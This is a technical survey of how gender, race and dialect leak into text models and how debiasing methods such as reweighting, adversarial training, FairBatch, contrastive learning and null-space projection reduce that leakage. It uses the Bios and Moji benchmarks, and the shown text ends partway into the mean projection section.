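# Comparing debiasing techniques for protected-attribute leakage in language models and text classifiers

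## What it means for a text model to leak a protected attribute

Protected-attribute leakage occurs when a machine-learning model or its output contains information that reveals a personal characteristic, such as gender, race or age, that should not affect the model's decisions. Text models are prone to it because people's wording varies with their background, and because writers describe men and women differently. A model that learns to sort messages by mood, or biographies by occupation, also learns these patterns along with the ones it needs. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed many debiasing techniques to remove this information, but they disagree about which work best.

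In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built several models that predict a person's occupation from an online biography, as a recruiter's software might. Their example is an invented nurse, Nancy Lee. The model has to predict "nurse" from text that says where Lee studied and mentions Lee's years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, without the opening sentence that names the job.

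In such a model, an encoder turns the text into a vector of numbers called the representation (*h*), and a classifier predicts the task label (*y*) from *h*. Here, the task label is the occupation, and the protected attribute (*z*) is gender.

The simplest of these models recorded only which words occur in a biography. It correctly labelled 71% of the male surgeons in the test data and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the model labelled correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would have seen a mostly male field as even more male. The team then removed first names and swapped the other gendered words for their opposites, such as *she* for *he*, without changing anything else. This changed 5.5% of the model's predictions and 12.2% of the predictions of a second model that averaged word vectors.

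### Why deleting names and pronouns is not enough

Text can reveal a person's gender even after the words that state it are deleted. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, gendered pronouns and the titles *Mr*, *Mrs* and *Ms*, which narrowed the gaps between men and women and left overall accuracy about the same. They then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations so that the occupation itself offered no clue. A word-occurrence classifier was 65.5% accurate and a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order, was 68.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

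Words such as *women*, *husband* and *mother* were the strongest indicators of gender. The occupation model also put more weight on *women* after the pronouns were removed, which suggests that the word was serving as a proxy for them. So much of the vocabulary correlates with gender to some degree that deleting every such word would leave the biographies unusable.

Large language models can detect protected attributes from fainter traces. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote résumés without names for the Singapore job market, varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The tested models recovered gender with F1 scores of 0.911 to 0.980 and ethnicity with scores of 0.925 to 0.997 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Most of the ethnic signal came from languages. For Gemini 3 Flash, removing the other three kinds of cue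 changed the ethnicity score little, and then removing languages too lowered it to 0.130.

Removing the language field from a résumé, which is as easy as removing the name, may not hide the applicant's ethnocultural group. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested this on 620 Australian résumés that all listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight models still identified the intended group, out of five, 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the prose contained explicit cues. With the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models, so how much leaks after redaction depends heavily on both the text and the model.

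### The definition

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave the definition of leakage that later work builds on. They write the model as $f(x) = c(h(x))$, where $x$ is the text, $h$ the encoder and $c$ the classifier. The attribute $z$ has leaked if one can train a new classifier $c'$ that predicts $z$ from $h(x)$ with better than chance accuracy, and is guarded otherwise.

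To test for leakage, researchers run texts through the trained model's encoder, then train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict *z* from the resulting vectors alone. They measure the attacker's accuracy on texts outside its training set. An adversary, by contrast, is trained together with the model, which learns to defeat it. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, attackers recovered attributes that an adversary had apparently removed. Chance accuracy is the score from always guessing the largest group, which is 50% for two equal groups and 20% for five.

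The definition is appealing because the classifier receives only *h*, so if *h* carries no information about *z*, the prediction cannot depend on *z*. But nobody can test every possible attacker in practice, so *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defines guarding relative to a stated class of classifiers. An attribute is "linearly guarded" if no linear classifier, one that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, can beat the majority guess. A neural network may still succeed on the same vectors, so an attacker's score is a lower bound on what the vectors contain.

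Leakage also depends on which texts are considered. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unreadable across a full set of biographies but readable within the nurses' biographies. This is conditional leakage, meaning what *h* reveals about *z* among texts with the same task label. It bears directly on fairness because a common complaint about biased models is that they treat two nurses, or two surgeons, differently.

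Large language models complicate this further because they produce many vectors for one text. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital records while hiding the patient's recorded race from attackers given the vector at the prompt's last word-piece. Those attackers performed close to the 20% chance level, but attackers given the average of all the prompt's vectors did substantially better. A claim that a model "does not leak race" therefore means little unless it specifies which vector the attacker received.

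### Leakage from labels, from predictions and from representations

The same word also covers leakage that involves no representation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, drew the distinctions in a study of images, and they carry over to text unchanged. (None of this concerns the other "data leakage" of machine learning, in which test data slip into the training data.)

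Their main dataset was COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. *Dataset leakage* is the accuracy of an attacker that uses only a photograph's true labels to predict whether the person in it is a man or a woman. On COCO it was 67.72%, against 50% by chance, because some objects appear more often with one gender. *Model leakage* is the accuracy of an attacker that uses the model's predictions instead. For a standard object-recognition model it was 70.46%.

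One cannot simply subtract the first figure from the second. The model makes mistakes, and random mistakes blur whatever the labels reveal, so an unbiased but imperfect model ought to leak less than the true labels do. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by flipping true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. The attacker then scored 60.53%. *Bias amplification* is the difference between the two at equal accuracy *a*:

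$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a) = 70.46 - 60.53 = 9.93$$

Here $\lambda_M$ is model leakage and $\lambda_D$ is dataset leakage. The team then discarded photographs until each object appeared about equally often with men and with women, and retrained the model.

| COCO training data | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Dataset leakage at the model's accuracy | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
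| Original | 67.72 | 70.46 | 60.53 | 9.93 |
| Balanced | 53.15 | 63.22 | 52.85 | 10.37 |

Balancing almost removed the leakage from the labels but did not change amplification. Wang and colleagues attribute this to features that nobody labelled, which therefore cannot be balanced. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children, whom nobody labelled, often appear in the cooking pictures. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children also appear more often with women in general, the model will predict cooking too often for women.

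The finding is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. Model leakage fell by about seven points, but the amount by which it exceeded leakage from the labels stayed constant. The balanced set also had only 6,156 training images instead of 22,826, and the model trained on it was clearly worse at its task. Still, the mechanism has an obvious counterpart in text, where nobody can label every turn of phrase. Elazar and Goldberg could correctly predict race from a sentiment model 64.5% of the time even though its training tweets were balanced.

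*Representation leakage*, as Elazar and Goldberg defined it, is the broadest of the three. A model computes its predictions from *h*, so the best possible attacker can recover the attribute from *h* at least as well as from the predictions. But a representation can also contain an attribute that does not affect the final decision. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) repeats the interpretability literature's standard warning that an attacker's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information.

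In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a classifier could use Llama-3.2-3B's internal states to identify the gender of the name at the end of a message with 71.7% accuracy, yet changing the name had no effect on the model's answers. Wording associated with women or men could be identified with 98.8% accuracy and did affect the answers. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that a user's stated race or gender shifted models' internal estimate of the user's expertise but barely changed the measured property of their answers. In its experiments, these estimates also influenced behaviour on other tasks, so an attribute that has little effect on one output may still cause harm elsewhere.

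The two résumé studies differ on how much demographic cues affect outcomes. Chen and Xiao found that the ethnocultural cues their models readily recognised moved suitability scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Tan and colleagues found systematic differences in outcomes that favoured cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The studies used different models, cues and countries, so neither result refutes the other. Representation leakage shows that a model could discriminate, but finding out whether it does requires examining its decisions.

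### Bios and Moji

Much of the evidence on debiasing comes from two English-language benchmarks, and their construction limits what any result on them can mean.

Bios is the biography dataset of De-Arteaga and colleagues. They searched web crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. The result was 397,340 biographies, including 118,400 of professors, the largest group, and 1,406 of rappers, the smallest. Later copies are slightly smaller because some pages have vanished from the web; Ravfogel and colleagues used 393,423 biographies. The dataset has strong stereotyping, meaning that the task label (occupation) is associated with the protected attribute (gender). In the training data used in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022), women are 90.8% of the nurses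 and 14.8% of the surgeons.

The gender label comes from the pronouns in each biography. Pronouns are a reasonable guide to how the subjects present themselves, since people often write their own biographies in the third person. But the label allows only two values, so experiments on Bios cannot show whether a technique protects people who fit neither. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme erases these people.

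Moji consists of tweets labeled as happy or sad and as African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE). The version that Han, Shen and colleagues describe has 100,000 tweets for training and 8,000 each for development and testing. The dataset's makers derived the sentiment labels from emojis in the original tweets, then deleted the emojis so that a model has to rely on the words.

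The dialect label is derived less directly, from both where an author tweets and which words the author uses. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, collected 59.2 million tweets with locations and looked up the racial make-up of the small census area each came from. They then fitted a statistical model that links words to these demographics and gives every tweet a probability of being AAE-like.

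This label is not the author's race, though researchers often treat it that way. Blodgett and colleagues stress that not all African Americans speak AAE and that not all AAE speakers are African American, and they call their census figures "a rough proxy" for the author's likely demographics. The label also depends partly on wording, so an attacker that reads wording is bound to find it, and Elazar and Goldberg describe the data as an extreme case for that reason. Moji probably overstates how easily race would leak from ordinary prose.

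Moji's training data are skewed on purpose, to imitate the stereotyping found in real datasets:

| Share of training tweets | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40% | 10% |
| Sad | 10% | 40% |

Each sentiment and each dialect makes up half of the tweets, so a blind guess at a tweet's dialect is right 50% of the time. Among happy tweets, the share in AAE is $0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8$, and the share of SAE among sad tweets is the same. If a model predicts sentiment perfectly, guessing AAE for every tweet it labels happy and SAE for every tweet it labels sad is therefore right 80% of the time. The model's predictions leak dialect at 80% even though they are all correct and the model may not use dialect at all.

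On the test set, each of the four combinations makes up 25%. The same perfect predictions and the same rule now give $25\% + 25\% = 50\%$, which is chance, even though the model has not changed. This is why Elazar and Goldberg train and test their attackers on balanced data. Otherwise, an attacker could score well by reading sentiment from *h*.

A model that looked only at dialect would get 80% of the training tweets' sentiments right, whereas Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment model reached 67.4% when it learned from balanced tweets. Using dialect is therefore an easier way to get a good training score, and real models rely on it at least partly. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained an ordinary sentiment model on the skewed mix and ran a linear attacker on the balanced test set, where perfect sentiment predictions would have revealed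 nothing about dialect. The attacker recovered dialect 70.09% of the time from the model's output scores and 85.56% of the time from its last hidden layer.

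## Techniques that change the training data or the training objective

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. On Moji's skewed tweets, relying on dialect lowers the loss, so ordinary training produces a model that relies on it. Developers can counter this by changing the examples the model learns from or by changing what the loss measures. They can also do both. The open-source library *fairlib* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) implements 14 debiasing methods, and users can apply several at once.

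Many of these methods are easiest to follow if one divides the training data into cells, one for each combination of task label and protected attribute. The average loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{y,z} \frac{n_{y,z}}{n}\,\mathcal{L}_{y,z}$$

where $n$ is the number of texts, $n_{y,z}$ is the number in a cell, and $\mathcal{L}_{y,z}$ is the average loss in that cell. In Moji's training data, happy AAE tweets outnumber happy SAE tweets four to one, so errors in the first cell have four times the effect on the total. A model can do badly on the small cells and still have a low average loss.

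### Downsampling and reweighting

Downsampling discards texts from the large cells until the cells are balanced. Reweighting keeps every text but multiplies its loss by a weight. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, describe a weight that is the inverse of the joint frequency of label and attribute:

$$w(y,z) = \frac{1}{p(y,z)} = \frac{n}{n_{y,z}}$$

For Moji's 100,000 training tweets, this gives:

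| Cell | Tweets | Share | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, AAE | 40,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Happy, SAE | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Sad, AAE | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Sad, SAE | 40,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 |

All four cells now count equally, so guessing sentiment from dialect alone no longer lowers the loss. Downsampling reaches the same balance by keeping 10,000 random tweets from each cell and discarding the other 60,000.

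Making every cell equal is known as joint balance. Conditional balance equalises the groups within each label but leaves the labels as common or rare as they were. An older formula, from Kamiran and Calders, uses the weight $P(y)P(z)/P(y,z)$, which makes label and attribute statistically independent and changes the overall frequency of neither. On Moji all three amount to the same thing, because both sentiments and both dialects are equally common. They differ when some labels are rare, as in this invented set of 1,000 biographies (the joint-balance weights are divided by four, so that the average weight is 1 in every column):

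| Cell | Biographies | Joint balance | Conditional balance | Kamiran–Calders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, woman | 90 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Nurse, man | 10 | 25 | 5 | 4.60 |
| Professor, woman | 450 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Professor, man | 450 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.92 |

Under joint balance, each of the ten male nurses counts 45 times as much as a professor, so a few texts can strongly affect the whole model. Han and colleagues warn that this makes joint balance highly sensitive to the size of the smallest groups. For tasks with one favourable outcome, such as getting a loan, they also propose an objective that balances the groups only among texts labelled with that outcome. If every label is treated as favourable, this objective becomes conditional balance.

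Downsampling can discard most of a dataset. Conditional balance, as Han and colleagues define it in their systematic evaluation, preserves the ratio between the labels, so the most lopsided occupation limits how many biographies any other occupation can keep. On Bios, conditional balance left about 37,000 of the 257,000 training biographies, and joint balance left about 5,000.

Both techniques need attribute labels for the training texts but not for the texts the finished model classifies. Neither uses the representation, so they target the performance gap between groups rather than leakage. The weights also reduce the influence of some texts, such as those about female nurses in the example. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) cautions that this can shift errors from one group to another.

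### Adversarial training

Adversarial training targets leakage directly, through an adversary that tries to predict the protected attribute from the representation *h*. As Elazar and Goldberg set it up, training pursues two objectives at once:

$$\min_{adv}\; L\big(adv(h(x)),\, z\big)$$

$$\min_{h,\,c}\; L\big(c(h(x)),\, y\big) - \lambda\, L\big(adv(h(x)),\, z\big)$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct answer. The first line trains the adversary to predict *z*. The second trains the encoder *h* and the task classifier *c* to predict *y* and, because of the minus sign, to increase the adversary's loss. The strength parameter λ sets the weight on the adversary's loss.

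One objective lowers the adversary's loss and the other raises it, and standard training software cannot do both in a single pass. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient-reversal layer. They wanted image features that would not differ between, for example, computer-generated digits and photographs of house numbers. The same layer works for features that should not differ between groups of people.

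The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass, it leaves *h* unchanged. Training then works backwards through the network to compute gradients, which give the direction in which each number should change to lower the loss. The layer multiplies the gradient coming from the adversary by −λ, so the encoder receives a reversed gradient. The adversary still receives the ordinary gradient and improves at its task.

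Suppose that slightly increasing one number in *h* would raise the task loss at a rate of 0.1 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.3. With λ = 1, the encoder receives a gradient of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for that number. Training moves against the gradient, so it increases the number, which makes the task a little harder and the attribute much harder to predict. With λ = 0.2, the gradient is 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.04, so training decreases the number because the task term is now larger than the adversary term.

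An untrained adversary produces mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to 1:

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1$$

where *p* is the fraction of training completed. By this formula λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. Elazar and Goldberg instead tried fixed values from 0.5 to 5, above which learning the main task became too unstable.

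The encoder learns to remove only the information that its current adversary can detect, so Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary. They first enlarged its hidden layer to as many as 8,000 units, then trained an ensemble of *k* adversaries at once and summed their losses. They started each adversary from different random values, hoping each would detect a different trace of the attribute.

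Different starting points do not guarantee this. In their work on diverse adversaries, Han and colleagues observed that the members of an ensemble tend to learn similar features, so that it behaves much like a single adversary. They added a penalty for overlap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}} \sum_{i \neq j} \left\lVert H_i^{\top} H_j \right\rVert_F^2$$

$H_i$ contains the features that adversary *i* computes from *h* before predicting the attribute, and the squared norm is the sum of the product's squared entries. The penalty is zero when the features of two adversaries are orthogonal, meaning that they do not overlap, and grows as they become more similar. Each adversary therefore has to use different features to detect the attribute, and the encoder has to hide the attribute from all of them. If $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$ is too large, training favours differences between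 the adversaries over accuracy, and they become poor at detecting the attribute.

Stereotyping in the data causes another difficulty. In Moji's training set, sentiment alone predicts dialect correctly 80% of the time, so an encoder can't hide dialect completely without hiding sentiment too. A variant in the *fairlib* library gives the adversary the task label as an additional input. Hiding the label then no longer lowers the adversary's accuracy, so training targets conditional leakage, which is the information about the protected attribute that remains once the label is known.

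Adversaries and rebalancing are still standard baselines for larger models. *FairLLaVA* (2026) used reweighting, resampling and an adversary as baselines for fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter language model on medical images and reports. The adversary took its input from three of the model's middle layers. *FairNVT* (2026), which injects noise, used adversarial fine-tuning as a baseline on Bios.

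### FairBatch and equal-opportunity losses

Reweighting sets fixed weights before training based only on the size of each cell, which may not reflect how hard the cell is to learn. Two other methods measure the model's performance on each cell during training and adjust the training in response.

Both aim for *equal opportunity*, which requires the same true positive rate for each group. If a model correctly labels 71% of male surgeons, it should also correctly label 71% of female surgeons. *Equalised odds* also requires equal false positive rates. *Demographic parity* requires the model to assign a label to the same share of each group, whatever the true labels are.

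Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, adjust how often each cell appears in the batches, the small random samples on which a model trains. Suppose the label of interest is "happy" and the groups are *a* and *b*. Happy tweets keep their overall share $P(\text{happy})$ of each batch, of which group *a* receives *s* and group *b* the rest. After each pass through the data, the algorithm compares the two groups' losses and updates *s*:

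$$s \leftarrow s + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{happy},a} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{happy},b}\big)$$

The group with the higher loss gets a larger share of the batch, and α sets how much the share changes at each step. With batches of 1,000 Moji tweets, each batch would start with about 400 happy AAE tweets and 100 happy SAE tweets. If the model had a higher loss on the happy SAE tweets and α were 0.01, the next batches would contain about 390 and 110.

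Roh and colleagues describe this as two nested optimisations. The inner one trains the model on the current mix, and the outer one searches for the mix with the smallest gap. They prove that *s* ends up within one step of its best value if there is only one gap to close and the losses meet mild conditions. The proof does not cover the non-convex losses typical of neural networks. For equalised odds, the algorithm keeps a separate share for each label and at each update adjusts only the share for the label with the largest gap. For demographic parity, it shifts the balance between labels within each group. In each case a developer only has to replace the code that selects batches, and can also apply the method to an existing model by training it further.

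Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, leave the batches alone and add the gap to the loss. The per-class form of their method is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{y}\sum_{z} \big|\mathcal{L}_{y,z} - \mathcal{L}_{y}\big|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the average loss over all texts with label *y*. The added term is zero only if, within each label, every group has the same loss.

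This penalty amounts to reweighting with weights that change during training. With two groups, one has a loss above their common average and the other below it, so the penalty adds λ to the worse-off group's share of the total loss and subtracts λ from the better-off group's share. In Moji, with λ = 0.05 and a higher loss on happy SAE tweets, the share for those tweets rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and the share for happy AAE tweets falls from 0.40 to 0.35. Unlike FairBatch's shares, these can fall below zero. If λ were 0.5, happy AAE tweets would have a share of −0.10, and training would make the model worse at classifying them.

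On texts whose true label is "happy", the average cross-entropy loss roughly estimates minus the logarithm of the true positive rate, so groups with equal losses should have similar rates. The estimate is rough because the loss depends on the probability the model gives the right label, while the true positive rate depends only on whether the prediction is correct. Predictions that give the right label probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as correct, although their losses are 0.67 and 0.01. Two groups can therefore have the same true positive rate and very different losses.

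The per-class form also ignores differences between labels. If the model has a loss of 1.5 on rappers of both genders and 0.3 on professors of both genders, the penalty is zero. The global form compares every cell with the overall average instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{y}\sum_{z} \big|\mathcal{L}_{y,z} - \mathcal{L}\big|$$

It penalises the model for doing badly on rappers as well as for treating male and female rappers differently.

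### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning moves the representations of texts treated as similar closer together and those of other texts further apart. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses it to bring together texts with the same task label while mixing the protected groups. This requires no adversary or other additional network.

The basic formula scores each text in a batch against all the others:

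$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scl}} = \sum_{i} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot h_p / \tau)}{\sum_{q \neq i} \exp(h_i \cdot h_q / \tau)}$$

$P(i)$ is the set of texts that should lie close to text *i*, here those with the same task label. All vectors have length 1, so $h_i \cdot h_p$ is largest when $h_i$ and $h_p$ point the same way. τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near texts from far ones. The loss is low when each text is closer to the texts that share its label than to the rest of the batch.

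To mix the groups, the method computes the same formula again, treating texts that share a protected attribute as partners, and reverses its sign. Training then pushes texts from the same group apart and pulls texts from different groups together. The full objective is the ordinary task loss plus these two terms, each with a weight.

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, distinguish two variants. The demographic-parity variant mixes the groups across the whole batch. The equal-opportunity variant mixes them separately within each task label and averages the results. The difference shows in how each term moves a pair of tweets:

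| Pair | Label term | Attribute term, demographic parity | Attribute term, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy AAE, happy AAE | Together | Apart | Apart |
| Happy AAE, happy SAE | Together | Together | Together |
| Happy AAE, sad AAE | Apart | Apart | No effect |
| Happy AAE, sad SAE | Apart | Together | No effect |

The last row shows a conflict in the demographic-parity variant. In Moji's training data, 68% of pairs with different sentiments also have different dialects, so the two terms pull most such pairs in opposite directions. The equal-opportunity variant avoids this conflict, but it doesn't remove what the task label itself reveals about the group. It also needs batches that contain both groups for each label, which is hard to arrange for an occupation with few women or few men. *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (Chi, Chang and colleagues,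 2022) develops a related method aimed at equalised odds.

### Gated models

All the techniques so far try to stop a model from using the protected attribute. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues also propose letting the model use it. Groups use language differently, so a single encoder that ignores the writer's group may fit the majority's usage but misinterpret everyone else's.

The gated model has one encoder that all texts share and an additional encoder for each group. For a tweet in African American English (AAE), the model computes one vector with the shared encoder and another with the AAE encoder, joins them and passes the result to the classifier. It therefore needs the protected attribute of every text during both training and prediction.

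When dialect and sentiment are correlated in the training data, giving the model the dialect encourages stereotyping, because the model can use dialect as a shortcut without first inferring it. Han and colleagues therefore combine the gate with balanced training, which removes the correlation from the data while still letting the model learn how each group expresses itself.

If the attribute is unknown at prediction time, the model can give every group's encoder equal weight. This approximates making one prediction for each possible group and averaging them:

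$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Developers can also use unequal weights to correct a biased model without retraining it, by choosing for each group how much to rely on the other group's encoder. The best settings Han and colleagues found for Moji were 0.64 and 0.99, so tweets in one dialect went almost entirely through the encoder meant for the other.

### Wasserstein-independence training

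Most of these methods need a protected-attribute label for every training text, and privacy law can make these labels hard to collect. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) reduces this need by training a separate model, called the "demonic" model, to predict the attribute. This model can learn from a small labelled sample (1% of the training set for Bios) or from a different dataset, such as artificial sentences that mention men and women. If the two datasets differ a lot, an extra term in the model's training brings their representations closer together.

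The demonic model then stays fixed while the main classifier trains. Each text passes through both, and each produces a hidden vector: $Z_y$ from the classifier and $Z_a$ from the demonic model. The objective is

$$\min\; L(\hat{y}, y) + \beta\, I_W(Z_y, Z_a), \qquad I_W(Z_y, Z_a) = W_1\big(p(Z_y, Z_a),\; p(Z_y)\,p(Z_a)\big)$$

The second term measures how strongly the two vectors depend on each other. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The first distribution consists of pairs of vectors from the same text, and the second of pairs in which $Z_a$ comes from a randomly chosen text. If the two vectors are independent, these distributions are identical and the distance is zero.

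A third network, the critic, estimates the distance by learning to score true pairs higher than shuffled ones. Training alternates between improving the critic and updating the classifier to shrink the difference in scores. The algorithm keeps the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01 so that the scores can't grow without limit. After training, developers discard the critic and the demonic model, so the finished classifier needs no attribute labels.

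The method resembles adversarial training, but the network that predicts the attribute does not adapt as the classifier changes. Its accuracy therefore limits what the method can promise. Two of Leteno and colleagues' lemmas together imply that

$$D \le \hat{D} + 4\,P(\hat{z} \neq z)$$

where $D$ is the demographic-parity gap, added up over labels and averaged over groups, $\hat{D}$ is the same quantity with the demonic model's guesses in place of the true attribute, and the last term is four times its error rate. For two groups of equal size, $D$ ranges from 0 to 1. The demonic model was 99% accurate on Bios and 88.5% accurate on Moji, so the last term is 0.04 on Bios but 0.46 on Moji, where the guarantee is correspondingly weak. Leteno and colleagues also describe a variant that measures dependence only among texts that the classifier labels correctly, which aims at equal opportunity instead.

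### Requirements and targets

All of these techniques require further training to debias a finished model, except for adjusting the encoder weights in a model that already has gates. The amount of training varies. In experiments on Moji and Bios, researchers have often kept a large pretrained encoder fixed and trained only a few small layers on top, which is quick but leaves the encoder's output unchanged.

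The techniques also differ in what they aim to fix. In their study of representational fairness, Shen and colleagues classify adversarial and contrastive training as methods that remove information from representations, and FairBatch and the global equal-opportunity loss as methods that reduce performance gaps directly. They expect gated models to have small performance gaps but high leakage.

| Technique | Attribute labels in training? | Attribute needed at prediction? | Needs retraining? | Main target |
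|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling, reweighting | Yes | No | Yes | Performance gaps |
| Adversarial training | Yes | No | Yes | Leakage from representations |
| FairBatch | Yes | No | Yes, or further training | Performance gaps |
| Equal-opportunity losses | Yes | No | Yes | Performance gaps |
| Contrastive, demographic parity | Yes | No | Yes | Leakage from representations |
| Contrastive, equal opportunity | Yes | No | Yes | Conditional leakage |
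| Gated model | Yes | Yes, unless the encoders are averaged | Yes | Performance gaps; uses the attribute on purpose |
| Wasserstein independence | A small sample, or labels from another dataset | No | Yes | Dependence between representations, in order to reduce gaps |

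## Techniques that erase an attribute from finished representations

Erasure edits the vectors an encoder produces, without retraining the encoder. A developer runs a sample of texts through the trained encoder, uses their attribute labels to work out one edit, and applies that edit to every later vector before it reaches the classifier. New texts don't need attribute labels.

The methods in this section are all linear, so they multiply each vector by a fixed matrix and may add a constant. The matrix is a projection, which removes one or more directions from the space. If the vectors had three numbers each, removing one direction would flatten them onto a plane. The methods differ in which directions they remove and where they move each vector.

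### Iterative null-space projection

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender from word vectors along directions they had picked by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for *he* and *she*. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*, learns the directions from labelled data instead. For an attribute with two groups, it works as follows:

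1. Train a linear classifier to predict *z* from *h*. This yields a vector of weights *w*, and the prediction depends on *h* only through the weighted sum $w \cdot h$.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along *w*:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, stopping when the new classifier can't beat the majority guess.

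After the edit, $w \cdot h$ is zero for every text, so the old classifier gives them all the same answer. (The vectors for which $w \cdot h = 0$ form the null space of *w*, hence the name.) A new classifier can often still predict the attribute, because many directions contain information about it. Each round removes one more dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe word vectors, using the words most strongly associated with men and with women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two sets apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from word pairs such as *woman* and *man* lowered it only to 80.7%.

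"Null It Out" debiases a text classifier by running INLP on the encoder's output and then retraining the final linear layer. It also adapts INLP to conditional leakage by training the attribute classifier in each round only on texts with one randomly chosen task label, such as nurses' biographies.

Accuracy falls more when the attribute and the task are more closely associated. The same team varied this association in Moji's tweets and measured the TPR gap, the difference between the groups' true positive rates. With no association, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% and the gap from 0.19 to 0.16. At the 80% skew of Moji's usual training data, accuracy fell from 84% to 67% and the gap from 0.45 to 0.15. The classifier had probably achieved some of the lost accuracy by using dialect as a shortcut.

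### When every linear predictor fails

INLP stops when the classifiers it has trained fail, which does not show that all others would. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when every linear predictor must fail. These three statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of *z* from *h* has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss.
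- The mean of *h* is the same in every group.
- Every number in *h* has zero covariance with *z*.

A constant predictor makes the same prediction for every text. A loss is convex if the average loss of several predictions is never lower than the loss of their average. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex.

Suppose the group means are equal. Because the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss on a group is at least the loss of its average prediction for that group. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's mean. The groups share a mean, so this prediction is the same for all of them, and a constant predictor that always made it would do at least as well.

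Now suppose two groups of equal size have different means, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. The best constant classifier ignores *h* and gives each group a probability of one half. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to its weights is $-\tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. This isn't zero, so a small step against the gradient gives a classifier with lower loss.

The theorem is about loss, but *Null It Out* defines "linearly guarded" in terms of accuracy, and the two criteria can give different results. Suppose *h* is a single number. In group A it is 1 for 80% of texts and −4 for the rest, and in group B it is −1 for 80% and 4 for the rest. Both means are zero, so a linear predictor trained to minimise cross-entropy learns nothing. Yet guessing A for every positive number and B for every negative one is right 80% of the time. Later work mostly uses "linearly guarded" for the equal-means condition,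 as does the rest of this section.

### Mean projection

The simplest way to make two means equal is to remove the line that joins them. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed this under the name mean projection:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{d \cdot h}{d \cdot d}\, d, \qquad d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

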